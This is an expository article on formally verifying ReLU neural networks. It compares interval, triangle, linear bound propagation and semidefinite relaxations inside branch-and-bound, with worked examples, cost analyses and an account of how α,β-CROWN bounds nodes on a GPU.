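# Semidefinite relaxations inside branch-and-bound and mixed-integer verification of neural networks

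## The verification problem, its relaxations and branch-and-bound

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given region. Its best-known application is the robustness of image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier assign the wrong label to an image, and researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot show that none exist, because even a tiny region around an image contains infinitely many other images, and a verifier has to cover them all at once.

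A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Incomplete verifiers are faster but may end without an answer. Most complete verifiers today use branch-and-bound, a general optimisation method that Land and Doig published in 1960. It splits a hard problem into easier cases and computes a bound for each, until the bounds determine the answer. The standard bounds are linear and quick to compute. Semidefinite programming (SDP), a kind of convex optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix, often gives tighter bounds but takes far longer.

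### The margin problem

Each layer of a feedforward ReLU network multiplies the previous layer's output vector by a fixed weight matrix, adds a fixed bias vector, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), y = max(z, 0), to every entry. Each entry is a neuron with input z and output y. The last layer omits the ReLU and returns one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

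Take an image x̂ whose correct class is i, and a region 𝒳 of inputs around it. For a rival class j, the margin at an input x is the score of class i minus the score of class j. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, write the verification problem as

minimise cᵀf(x) over all x in 𝒳,

where f(x) is the vector of scores and c has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The layer equations enter as constraints. There is one such problem for each rival class, and if every minimum is positive, no input in 𝒳 can receive a wrong label. The region is usually an ℓ∞ box, in which each coordinate may move by at most ε, or an ℓ2 ball, in which the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most ρ.

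This form covers more than robustness. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) explains that any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs can be written as a few extra layers at the end of the network. The extended network has a single output, which is positive exactly when the property holds.

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. Without the ReLUs, the problem over a box would be a linear program, but the kinks in the ReLUs divide the input region into pieces, and the network follows a different linear formula on each piece. Verifiers therefore solve a convex relaxation, which minimises over a larger, convex set containing every true behaviour of the network and some impossible ones. The relaxation's minimum can never exceed the true minimum, and the difference between the two is called the relaxation gap.

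If the lower bound is positive, the true minimum is positive too, and the property is proved, however large the gap between them. A negative bound is inconclusive because it can mean either that an adversarial example exists or that the relaxation was too loose, as Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio explain in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*. Verification tools report this outcome as "unknown".

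### Unstable neurons and the triangle relaxation

Suppose that, over the whole region, a neuron's input z stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. In both cases the ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each unstable ReLU with three linear inequalities:

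y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. Together the three enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which gives the triangle relaxation its name. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) place it in a general framework and note that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter. When every unstable neuron is relaxed this way, minimising the margin over a box is a linear program.

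The area of the triangle is |l|u/2, so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter, and tight bounds matter a great deal. The crudest way to compute them is interval arithmetic, which pushes the range of each input through the network layer by layer and treats every neuron separately. Ehlers improved on this by solving two linear programs per neuron, one for its minimum and one for its maximum, then rebuilding the triangles with the new bounds and repeating this if necessary.

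A two-neuron network that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, used to compare relaxations is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  y₁ = max(z₁, 0),  y₂ = max(z₂, 0).

Let the margin be 2.6 − y₁ − y₂. When both neurons are active, y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. The true minimum margin is therefore 0.6, so the property holds.

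Interval arithmetic puts both z₁ and z₂ between −2 and 2, so both neurons are unstable and each output can reach 2. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 2.6 − 4 = −1.4. The linear program with triangle relaxations gives a tighter bound of −0.4, attained at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where the triangles allow y₁ = y₂ = 1.5 but the real network gives y₁ = y₂ = 1. This bound is also negative, so the answer is still "unknown".

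### Linear bound propagation

A verifier can get bounds of this kind without a linear programming solver. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which keeps only one line above and one line below each ReLU and carries them backward from the output to the input. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is y = αz, which is a valid bound for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU.

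On the two-neuron network the backward pass starts from the margin, 2.6 − y₁ − y₂. Both outputs have negative coefficients, and a large y lowers the margin, so the safe replacement for each is its upper line, (z + 2)/2. (For a positive coefficient the lower line would be the safe one.) This gives

margin ≥ 2.6 − (z₁ + 2)/2 − (z₂ + 2)/2 = 0.6 − (z₁ + z₂)/2.

The next step replaces z₁ and z₂ with their formulas in terms of the inputs. Their sum is 2x₁ because x₂ cancels, so the bound becomes 0.6 − x₁. Its minimum over the box is −0.4, at x₁ = 1, which equals the linear program's bound. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it does not track that both neurons depend on x₂.

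In a deeper network the pass repeats these two steps at every layer, replacing each ReLU with a line chosen by the sign of its coefficient and then substituting the layer's weights. This gives a lower bound aᵀx + b on the margin. The minimum of this bound is aᵀx̂ + b − ε‖a‖₁ over a box of half-width ε, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and aᵀx̂ + b − ρ‖a‖₂ over an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ, where ‖a‖₂ is the Euclidean length of a. The same procedure gives the bounds l and u for each hidden neuron, layer by layer from the first, by treating that neuron as the output.

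All of this is matrix multiplication, and Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can search for slopes that give a better one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that with the best slopes, and with the neuron bounds held fixed, the backward pass reaches the optimum of the triangle linear program.

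That optimum also limits what any method that relaxes ReLUs one at a time can certify. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle relaxation to optimality for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each image, they compared the largest box that the relaxation could certify with the smallest box in which projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, found an adversarial example. The attack's radius was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger. Solving the relaxation exactly certified little more than a method that uses the same linear relaxation but needs much less computation. Part of the gap between the relaxation and the attack could arise because PGD misses adversarial examples that exist. But the relaxation also fell well short of the exact answer where a mixed-integer solver could compute it. Salman and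 colleagues described the limit as a barrier and placed semidefinite relaxations outside it.

### From quadratic constraints to a semidefinite program

Raghunathan and colleagues begin from an exact description of the ReLU. The equation y = max(z, 0) holds precisely when

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0.

The last constraint forces y to equal either 0 or z, and the first two make it the larger of them. The input bounds can also be written as quadratic constraints, since a coordinate x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. The resulting problem, which has a linear objective with linear and quadratic constraints, is equivalent to the original and just as hard.

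The relaxation comes from treating products as variables. The vector v contains the number 1, all the inputs and all the neuron outputs, and the matrix P = vvᵀ contains all their pairwise products. The entry for 1 times y is y, and the entry for y times y is y². The quadratic constraints are now linear in the entries of P. For instance, y(y − z) = 0 means that the entry for y² equals yz, which is a weighted sum of entries of P because z is a weighted sum of earlier variables.

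A matrix P has the form vvᵀ, where the first entry of v is 1, exactly when its top-left entry is 1, it is positive semidefinite (wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w), and it has rank one. Only the rank condition is not convex. Dropping it leaves a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear objective over positive semidefinite matrices subject to linear constraints. Every true behaviour of the network still corresponds to a feasible matrix, so the minimum is a valid lower bound on the margin.

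The two-neuron network shows where the extra strength comes from. Any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products, so the SDP in effect replaces each number with a vector. There is a unit vector e standing for the constant 1, and a variable's value is the length of its vector's projection on e. The box constraints say that the vectors for x₁ and x₂ have length at most 1. The constraint y₁(y₁ − z₁) = 0 puts the vector for y₁ on a sphere that has the vector for z₁ as a diameter, and the furthest such a sphere reaches along e is half of (e·z₁ + |z₁|). Adding the two neurons gives

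y₁ + y₂ ≤ e·x₁ + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2.

The first term is at most 1. For the second, the parallelogram law gives |z₁|² + |z₂|² = 2|x₁|² + 2|x₂|² ≤ 4, so |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2√2. Hence y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + √2, about 2.41, and the margin is at least 0.19. The SDP attains this value, so the bound is the exact optimum of the relaxation. Because the lower bound on the margin is positive, it proves the property without splitting.

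| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Relaxation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Triangle relaxation or one backward pass | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| SDP relaxation | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| True minimum | 0.6 | 0 |

The triangles constrain y₁ and y₂ separately, while the matrix relates them through the inputs they share. The SDP's advantage grows with size. For a layer of m neurons with random ±1 weights on d inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the triangle relaxation's estimate of the largest sum of the outputs is at least md/2, while the SDP's estimate is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

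For a single neuron, the order is reversed. If z lies between −1 and 3, then at z = 0 the triangle limits y to 0.75, while the SDP allows y up to about 0.87. The two relaxations therefore complement each other, and later work often adds the triangle's upper inequality to the SDP as a linear constraint on the matrix entries, as Lan and colleagues do. This inequality is an example of a cut, a constraint that removes points from a relaxation without removing any true network behaviour.

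An SDP also needs good interval bounds for the hidden neurons. In the vector picture, a longer vector for z lets y exceed its true value by more, so keeping the vectors short tightens the relaxation. The constraint y² ≤ (l + u)y − lu, applied to every hidden neuron with its own output bounds l and u, limits their length. When Raghunathan and colleagues left these constraints out of the hidden layers, certification failed on more than 90% of the test images.

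With the constraints in place, their results on real networks were strong. They tested 1,000 MNIST digits with a box of half-width 0.1 on three networks, none of them trained for the SDP relaxation. On a four-layer network trained to resist PGD, the attack succeeded on 9% of the digits, the SDP left 18% uncertified and the linear program left 100% uncertified. On a two-layer network whose training had limited its gradients, the attack succeeded on 15%, the SDP left 20% uncertified and the linear program left 97%. The linear program came close to the SDP only on the network trained for the linear relaxation, where it left 22% uncertified against the SDP's 20%. The 100% figure needs some caution, because both relaxations took their neuron bounds from interval arithmetic, and on a four-layer network sharper bounds would have helped the linear program too.

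### Branch-and-bound

When the bound for the whole region is negative, a complete verifier splits the problem and bounds each subproblem. The subproblems are nodes of a tree whose root is the unsplit problem. Bunel and colleagues described the general algorithm and showed that several earlier verifiers, including Ehlers's, are special cases of it. The algorithm determines the sign of the margin as follows.

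1. Take an open node and compute a lower bound on its margin with some relaxation.
2. If the bound is positive, prune the node, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
3. Otherwise evaluate the network at one or more inputs in the node. If one of them has a negative margin, stop and report it as a counterexample.
4. If none does, choose an unstable neuron or an input direction and split the node in two.
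5. Repeat until no open nodes are left. The property is then proved.

At any moment, the smallest lower bound among the open nodes is a valid lower bound for the whole problem, excluding the parts already proved positive. The designer chooses the order in which to visit nodes, how to split them, and how to bound them.

A ReLU split on an unstable neuron creates two subproblems, an active case with z ≥ 0 and y = z, and an inactive case with z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Neither needs a triangle for that neuron. On the two-neuron network with linear bounds, the root has bound −0.4. Splitting the first neuron gives an inactive case with bound 0.6, which the algorithm prunes, and an active case whose bound is still −0.4, because at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the second neuron's triangle allows y₂ = 1 where the true value is 0. Splitting the second neuron inside the active case gives two nodes with bound 0.6 each, which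 completes the proof after five nodes. Because a split can leave the bound unchanged on one side, the choice of neuron matters a good deal, and Bunel and colleagues devised a quick score that estimates how much each split would raise the bound.

An input split halves the input region along one coordinate. In the example, halving x₁ gives a bound of −0.07 on the half with x₁ ≥ 0, and halving x₂ there raises the bound to 0.1 on both quarters, so this also takes five nodes. Bunel and colleagues list some advantages of input splits, including that a smaller region tightens the bounds on neurons in every layer and that the two halves can never contain contradictory assumptions. But an image has hundreds or thousands of input coordinates, and halving one of them changes little. For large image networks, they found ReLU splits much more effective.

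ReLU splits also guarantee that the search ends. A network with N unstable neurons at the root has at most 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive states, so the tree has at most 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 1 nodes. In a node where every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the set of inputs that produce those states is defined by linear inequalities. If the original input region is a box, a linear program then finds the exact minimum margin in that node or shows that the node contains no inputs. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Input splits have no such last level, because the boxes can be split indefinitely. The search then ends only when the relaxation gap is small enough to determine the sign of the margin.

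The guarantee depends on the final linear program, which a simple backward pass does not solve. In a fully split node, the pass minimises a linear function over the entire input region and ignores the conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 that define the node, so it may return a negative bound even if the node is safe or empty. A node is empty, for example, if it requires two neurons with inputs z and −z − 1 to both be active. Xu and colleagues showed that branch-and-bound with such bounds alone is incomplete, and they restored completeness by calling a linear programming solver only for the few nodes that needed it.

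In the worst case the tree has 2ᴺ leaves, too many to examine for any network of useful size, so a practical verifier depends on pruning high in the tree, and tighter bounds let it prune higher. On the two-neuron network, one semidefinite bound was enough where linear bounding needed five. Each linear bound took only a few lines of arithmetic, however, while the time to solve an SDP grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, as Chiu and colleagues note. In a fixed time, a verifier can compute semidefinite bounds at fewer nodes or linear bounds at more nodes, and it is an open question when the first choice is better.

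## How many nodes a tighter bound must save

A verifier that bounds its nodes one after another takes as long as the number of nodes times the time per bound. Many verifiers now bound batches of nodes on a GPU, so for a tree of N nodes the total time is roughly

T ≈ N · t / p,

where t is the time one bound takes from start to finish and p is the number of nodes the hardware bounds in parallel. The quotient t/p is the effective time per node. The formula ignores the time for choosing splits and looking for counterexamples, because bounding usually takes most of the time.

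### The break-even condition

Suppose a verifier can choose between a loose bound, with N₁, t₁ and p₁, and a tight one, with N₂, t₂ and p₂. The tight bound finishes first exactly when

N₁/N₂ > r, where r = (t₂/p₂) / (t₁/p₁).

A tighter bound saves time only if it cuts the number of nodes by a larger factor than r, the factor by which it increases the effective time per node. Effective time is the time for a batch divided by the number of nodes in it, so parallelism matters as much as speed. If a GPU finishes 400 linear bounds in 0.4 seconds and a solver finishes one SDP in 10 seconds, the SDP takes 25 times as long as the whole batch, but r is 10,000 because each linear bound takes effectively 0.001 seconds.

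A modest reduction in depth can offset a factor of 10,000, because trees grow exponentially with depth. A full binary tree of depth D has 2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, and removing its last k levels divides that number by about 2ᵏ. A bound that is r times slower must therefore remove about log₂ r levels to compensate, which is about ten levels for r = 1,000 and a little over thirteen for r = 10,000.

The condition can also be written in terms of the bounds. Suppose the loose bound at a node is −b and every split raises it by i. The subtree then has depth b/i and about 2^(b/i + 1) − 1 nodes. If the tight bound is higher than the loose one by g at every node, the subtree is g/i levels shallower, and the tight bound is worthwhile when g > i · log₂ r. For r = 1,000, g must exceed the gain from about ten splits.

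*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) uses this estimate to choose between two linear relaxations in a verifier. The verifier measures g once at the root and keeps a moving average of i as it descends. It switches to the tighter relaxation in any subtree where the estimated ratio of sizes exceeds a rough estimate of the overhead. The verifier can then settle easy properties with the faster relaxation and use the tighter one in the hard parts of the tree.

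Two features of real trees make the estimate inaccurate. First, a tighter bound shrinks the tree only if it removes a whole level. Kazachkov, Le Bodic and Sankaranarayanan (2021) show this for cuts in *An Abstract Model for Branch and Cut*. If each split raises the bound by 3 and the target is 8 above the root's bound, branching alone needs three levels and 15 nodes. Each round of cuts at the root adds one node to the tree and raises the bound by 1. After one round, the remaining gap of 7 still takes three levels, so the tree grows to 16 nodes. After a second round, the gap is 6, which takes only two levels, so the tree shrinks to 9 nodes.

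Second, many trees are lopsided. If one child of every split is pruned immediately, each level below the root has only two nodes, so saving k levels saves only 2k nodes. A slow bound will rarely reduce the total solving time in such a tree.

### What one semidefinite bound costs

Lan and colleagues solve their SDPs with MOSEK, a commercial solver that uses an interior-point method. Such a method approaches the optimum through the interior of the feasible set and solves a large linear system at every step. For a matrix with n rows and m equality constraints, one iteration takes

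O(n³m + n²m² + m³) time and O(n² + m²) memory.

The first two terms come from setting up a system of m equations, and the third from solving it.

For a network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the SDP from the previous section that uses one matrix for the whole network has m = 2,785 constraints and a matrix with n = 1,285 rows. The three terms then add up to about 2 × 10¹³ operations.

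*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) estimates the computation for a split by counting about one multiplication per weight and one per ReLU in a backward pass. For the same network, that comes to roughly 119,000 multiplications. Dividing the earlier count by this one gives more than 10⁸, about the number of nodes in a full binary tree with 27 levels.

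This is too pessimistic. The formula is a worst case that omits constant factors, and each constraint in a network SDP involves only a few entries of the matrix, which a good solver exploits. Faster interior-point methods also exist. *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2020) reduces the dominant term in the time per iteration to mn² in most cases, which is the time needed to read the constraints. For problems whose solution has low rank, *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming* (2024) reports time per inner iteration that grows as n³ regardless of m. Even n³ is about 2 × 10⁹ here, equivalent to some 18,000 backward passes for a single iteration. The standard theory allows on the order of √n · log(1/ε) iterations for accuracy ε, as *Complexity of Chordal Conversion for Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Small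 Treewidth* (2023) states.

Linear bounds can also take many passes through the network. Optimising the slopes takes many, and recomputing the neuron bounds after each split takes two more for every neuron in the later layers, up to 800 in this network and thousands in medium-sized convolutional networks. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) therefore compute the hidden neurons' bounds only at the root. This loosens the bounds but lets them visit more nodes in the same time, which worked better overall in their experiments.

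Memory limits p. With 3,072 inputs and 10,000 neurons, n² + m² is about 1.1 × 10⁸ numbers, or 0.9 gigabytes in double precision, for a single node. Linear bounds also allow less parallelism as networks grow, though they start with much more. On one GPU, Ferrari and colleagues bound 100 to 400 nodes at a time for a network with 3,604 activations, and between one and eight for a network with 88,500.

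First-order methods avoid the large linear system. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) solves the dual SDP with memory proportional to the number of activations and a fixed number of forward and backward passes per iteration. The time to compute a bound is then a multiple of the time for one pass, and r depends mostly on how many iterations the solver needs.

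### A ball and a box

A small family of problems includes cases where a tighter bound saves very many nodes and cases where it saves none. The network has d inputs and d neurons, and each neuron reads one input, so yᵢ = max(xᵢ, 0). The margin is τ − (y₁ + … + y_d), and the input vector has Euclidean length at most 1. The sum reaches its maximum of √d when every input equals 1/√d, so the true minimum margin is τ − √d.

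Over the ball each input ranges between −1 and 1, and the top edge of every triangle is (xᵢ + 1)/2. With d = 2 and τ = 1.5, the largest value of (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 over the ball is 1.707, so the root's bound is 1.5 − 1.707 = −0.207. Splitting the first neuron gives an inactive case with bound 0.5, which the verifier prunes, and an active case with bound 1.5 − √1.25 − 0.5 = −0.118. Splitting the second neuron in the active case gives bounds of 0.086 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the proof is complete after five nodes.

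The SDP needs one node. In the vector picture, the projection of yᵢ on the unit vector e is at most (e·xᵢ + |xᵢ|)/2, which is at most |xᵢ|. The ball constraint limits the sum of the squared lengths |xᵢ|² to 1, so the lengths add up to at most √d. The SDP bound is therefore τ − √d, which is the exact answer and equals 0.086 for d = 2.

Now let d = 16 and τ = 4.5, so that the true minimum is 0.5. In a node with a active and k undecided neurons, the triangle bound is

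4.5 − √(a + k/4) − k/2.

Tighter neuron bounds and the split conditions cannot improve this bound, because an undecided input still ranges over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and the point that attains the bound already satisfies the splits. With seven or more undecided neurons, the bound is at most 4.5 − √1.75 − 3.5 ≈ −0.32, whatever the states of the others. All 1,023 nodes down to depth 9 therefore fail and must be split in two, so the tree has at least 2,047 nodes.

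Applying the formula at each depth gives the full count, which does not depend on the order of the splits because the neurons are interchangeable. The table lists the count for four sizes, with τ = √d + 0.5 so that the true minimum margin is always 0.5.

| Inputs d | Triangle bound at the root | Nodes with triangle bounds | Nodes with SDP bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | −2.5 | 175 | 1 |
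| 16 | −5.5 | 15,473 | 1 |
| 25 | −9.5 | 5,523,853 | 1 |

If the SDP were 1,000 times slower per node, it would be slower overall at 9 inputs and much faster at 16. The estimate from the break-even condition is fairly accurate here. For d = 16, the first split raises the bound by 0.32 in the active case and 0.56 in the inactive case, an average of 0.44. The bound at the root must rise by 5.5, so the predicted tree has about 11,000 nodes. This example illustrates a general theorem about balls that Chiu and colleagues prove.

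The SDP has no advantage on the box where every input lies between −1 and 1. The sum of the top edges is largest when all inputs equal 1, where both the sum and the real network's output equal d. The triangle bound is therefore exact, and both methods need one node. On the ball, the SDP's whole advantage came from the constraint that ties the inputs together and prevents them from all being 1 at once. The triangle bound is not exact on every box, though, as the two-neuron network in the previous section showed.

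### Measured trees

In experiments with linear bounds, tighter bounds sometimes save enough nodes to make up for their extra time and sometimes don't. Bunel and colleagues compared Ehlers's verifier, Planet, with their own method, which used the same relaxation and branching rule but recomputed all the neuron bounds at every node by linear programming. Planet took 1.5 milliseconds per node and the tighter method took 1.69 seconds, so r was about 1,100, or about ten levels of branching. The tighter method still solved clearly more properties on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. The comparison is rough because the two programs were also written in different languages and used different linear programming solvers.

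On an MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs, the same method solved none of the problems within 100 seconds. A linear program took 0.17 seconds, so solving two per neuron could take up to seven minutes at a single node. The best method on this network solved one linear program per node and computed its neuron bounds with formulas that are fast to evaluate.

Ferrari and colleagues tried a method between these extremes, adding multi-neuron constraints to the backward pass. These are linear inequalities that hold jointly for a small group of neurons. On a residual network with 10,340 activations, they raised the average time without any branching from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds. If we take this factor of 33 as r, the constraints had to save about five levels. They cut the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude, which is seven to ten levels. With the branching rule unchanged, the verifier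 proved 47 of 100 images robust instead of 42, and the average time fell from 247 to 213 seconds. The average shows little of the gain because queries that hit the ten-minute limit dominate it. The constraints made little difference on easy properties, but some hard ones took up to 33 times longer when both the constraints and the branching rule designed for them were removed.

Ferrari and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the choice of split. They divided each candidate's expected gain by the number of operations needed to bound its children, which made verification about 50% faster.

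### What the accounting leaves out

Verifiers run under a time limit, so the number of properties solved matters more than the total time. Suppose the limit is 300 seconds, and the loose bound takes an effective millisecond per node while the tight one takes a second. The loose bound can finish a full tree of depth 17 and the tight one a full tree of depth 7. If the tight bound needs depth 8 and the loose one depth 20, the tight bound would finish about four times sooner, but neither finishes within the limit. Doubling the limit gives each one more level. If a single bound takes longer than the limit, as it could in Bunel and colleagues' MNIST test, the size of its tree is irrelevant.

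The time per bound also varies between nodes. A child differs from its parent by one constraint, so a solver that can resume from the parent's solution may need far less time below the root. Integer programming solvers depend heavily on such warm starts, but interior-point methods benefit little from them. The right r is therefore the ratio at a typical node, which can be much worse for the SDP than the ratio at the root. This difference matters because the SDPs that Lan and colleagues solve take minutes to hours per image.

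A verifier can also use the SDP as a filter, computing its bound only once, at the root. If the SDP settles the query, no branching is needed; otherwise, the time spent on it is lost. On every query, the SDP takes as long as r nodes of the loose method. If it settles a share q of the queries, and the loose method would have needed N nodes on average for those, the filter saves time overall when qN > r. With r = 10,000 and one query in five settled, N must exceed 50,000.

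When the filter fails, little of its work carries over to the children. They inherit the SDP's bound, but a negative bound doesn't verify them, and their linear bounds must be computed from the triangle relaxation again. A cut found at the root, by contrast, tightens every node below it, but also slows each one down. Han and Kazachkov (2026), in *The Strength of Root Cuts in an Extended Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model*, prove that if every split improves the bound equally in both children, at least one of the fastest trees has all its cuts at the root.

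This can fail when the gains are unequal. In one of their examples, a tree with a single cut at the root has 10 nodes and takes 12.7 units of time, while a tree that branches first and cuts only in some subtrees has 11 nodes and takes 12.2. ReLU splits usually have unequal gains, such as the 0.32 and 0.56 on the ball. For a semidefinite bound at the root to save time without settling the query there, the verifier has to turn it into something the child nodes can reuse, such as a cut, tighter neuron bounds or a linear function of the input.

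## How α,β-CROWN makes a node cheap

Semidefinite bounds have to compete with very fast linear ones. The leading linear verifier, α,β-CROWN, took first place in the 2026 neural network verification competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), its developers describe it as linear bound propagation on a GPU, inside branch-and-bound, with several additions that tighten the bounds. Its core is the backward pass described earlier, with two sets of adjustable numbers. The α values set the lower line under each unstable ReLU, and the β values add the node's ReLU split constraints to the pass. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced β and optimised it together with α.

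### Choosing the lower lines

Take the two neurons from before, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, on the box where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

0.3 − x₁ + y₁ + y₂.

(A third neuron that is always active, with input x₁ + 1, can carry x₁ to the output.) The true minimum is 0.3, at x₁ = x₂ = 0. Both outputs have positive coefficients, so the backward pass replaces each with its lower line αz:

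margin ≥ 0.3 + (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂.

Over the box, the minimum of the right-hand side is

0.3 − |α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|.

Both neurons range from −2 to 2, so the original CROWN rule sets both slopes to 1 and gives a bound of −0.7. Setting both slopes to ½ gives the exact bound, 0.3. Gradient ascent finds these slopes by starting from 1 and lowering both together. Steps of 0.1 give bounds of −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, and the verifier can stop at the fourth because it is positive.

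The automatic differentiation software used to train networks can compute the gradients, because the whole backward pass consists of matrix products and simple choices between lines. After each step, the verifier clips every α to the interval [0, 1]. A neuron with a negative coefficient has no α because the pass uses its upper line, which l and u fully determine.

### Carrying a split into the backward pass

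Now suppose the verifier has split the first neuron and is bounding the active case, where y₁ = z₁. The backward pass gives

margin ≥ 0.3 + x₂ + α₂(x₁ − x₂),

and the minimum of this over the box is −0.7 for every α₂ between 0 and 1. The unsplit problem had a bound of 0.3, so the split has made things worse. The pass applies y₁ = z₁ on the whole box, including the half where z₁ is negative and the real output is 0.

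The multiplier β repairs this. In the active case z₁ ≥ 0, so subtracting βz₁ from the margin can only lower it, for any β ≥ 0. A lower bound on the reduced quantity is therefore also a lower bound on the margin:

margin ≥ margin − βz₁ ≥ 0.3 + (α₂ − β)x₁ + (1 − α₂ − β)x₂.

The minimum over the box is 0.3 − |α₂ − β| − |1 − α₂ − β|, which reaches 0.3 at α₂ = β = ½. Reaching 0.3 requires adjusting both parameters, because with β = 0 the bound is −0.7 for every slope α₂, and with α₂ = 1 it is at most −0.7 for every multiplier β. In the inactive case z₁ ≤ 0, so the pass adds βz₁ instead of subtracting it, and the same values give 0.3.

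The same method works for deeper networks. When the backward pass reaches a ReLU layer, it replaces each unsplit unstable neuron with a line. For each split neuron, it uses the exact linear formula and then adds −β or +β to the coefficient of the neuron's input, depending on the direction of the split. It then substitutes the layer's weights and continues to the preceding layer. For fixed β, this has the same asymptotic complexity as the plain pass. The result is a linear function of the network's input whose coefficients depend on β. Over a box or ball, this function has a closed-form minimum that is concave in β.

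Wang and colleagues prove that, with the neuron bounds l and u held fixed, the best α and β give exactly the optimum of the triangle linear program with all the split constraints. Earlier verifiers computed this optimum by calling a linear programming solver at every node. β-CROWN approaches it from below using only backward passes.

The bound can also be tighter than that of a linear program with fixed triangles, because l and u come from backward passes with their own α and β, and tuning these narrows the triangles. A network with L layers of d neurons has on the order of L²d² such parameters, too many to optimise, so neurons in the same layer share the same α and β.

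Optimising α and β jointly made the verifier faster in an experiment on 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 network called Base, with a time limit of one hour. The verifier took 118 seconds on average when it optimised both, and about 163 seconds when it optimised only one.

### Every step is already a bound

The derivations require only that 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0. Any values in those ranges give a valid bound (in exact arithmetic), so stopping the ascent before it converges can loosen the bound but cannot produce a false proof. Wang and colleagues run 20 steps of Adam, a standard gradient method, and use the resulting bound.

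The multipliers also let the verifier detect empty nodes, which it cannot do with plain backward passes. In the earlier example, the node requires two neurons with inputs z and −z − 1 to both be active. With the same multiplier β on each, the pass subtracts βz and β(−z − 1) from the margin. The z terms cancel and leave +β, so the bound rises without limit as β grows. Once the bound is above zero, the verifier prunes the node without needing a linear programming solver to confirm that it is empty.

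Branch-and-bound with β-CROWN is complete. Once every unstable neuron has been split, there are no triangles left and no α to choose. The bound is then concave in β, and gradient ascent with a line search converges to the exact minimum. This guarantee is mostly theoretical because, according to Wang and colleagues, real runs usually finish or time out long before the verifier has split them all.

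### Thousands of nodes in one batch

All nodes of a tree share the same network weights and differ only in their splits and their α and β values. The backward pass bounds a node by multiplying a row of coefficients by a weight matrix, so the verifier can bound a thousand nodes together by stacking their rows and performing one larger multiplication, which a GPU handles well.

The search therefore runs in rounds. In each round, the verifier takes up to n open nodes from its list and picks an unstable neuron to split in each node. It then bounds the resulting children, up to 2n of them, in parallel with 20 ascent steps. For each child, it evaluates the real network at the input that minimises the linear bound to check whether that input is a counterexample. It discards the children with positive bounds and returns the rest to the list. On one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, Wang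 and colleagues used n = 1,024 for the small CIFAR-10 networks and 4,096 for some others. For a larger convolutional network and a residual network, they used 10 and 8 respectively.

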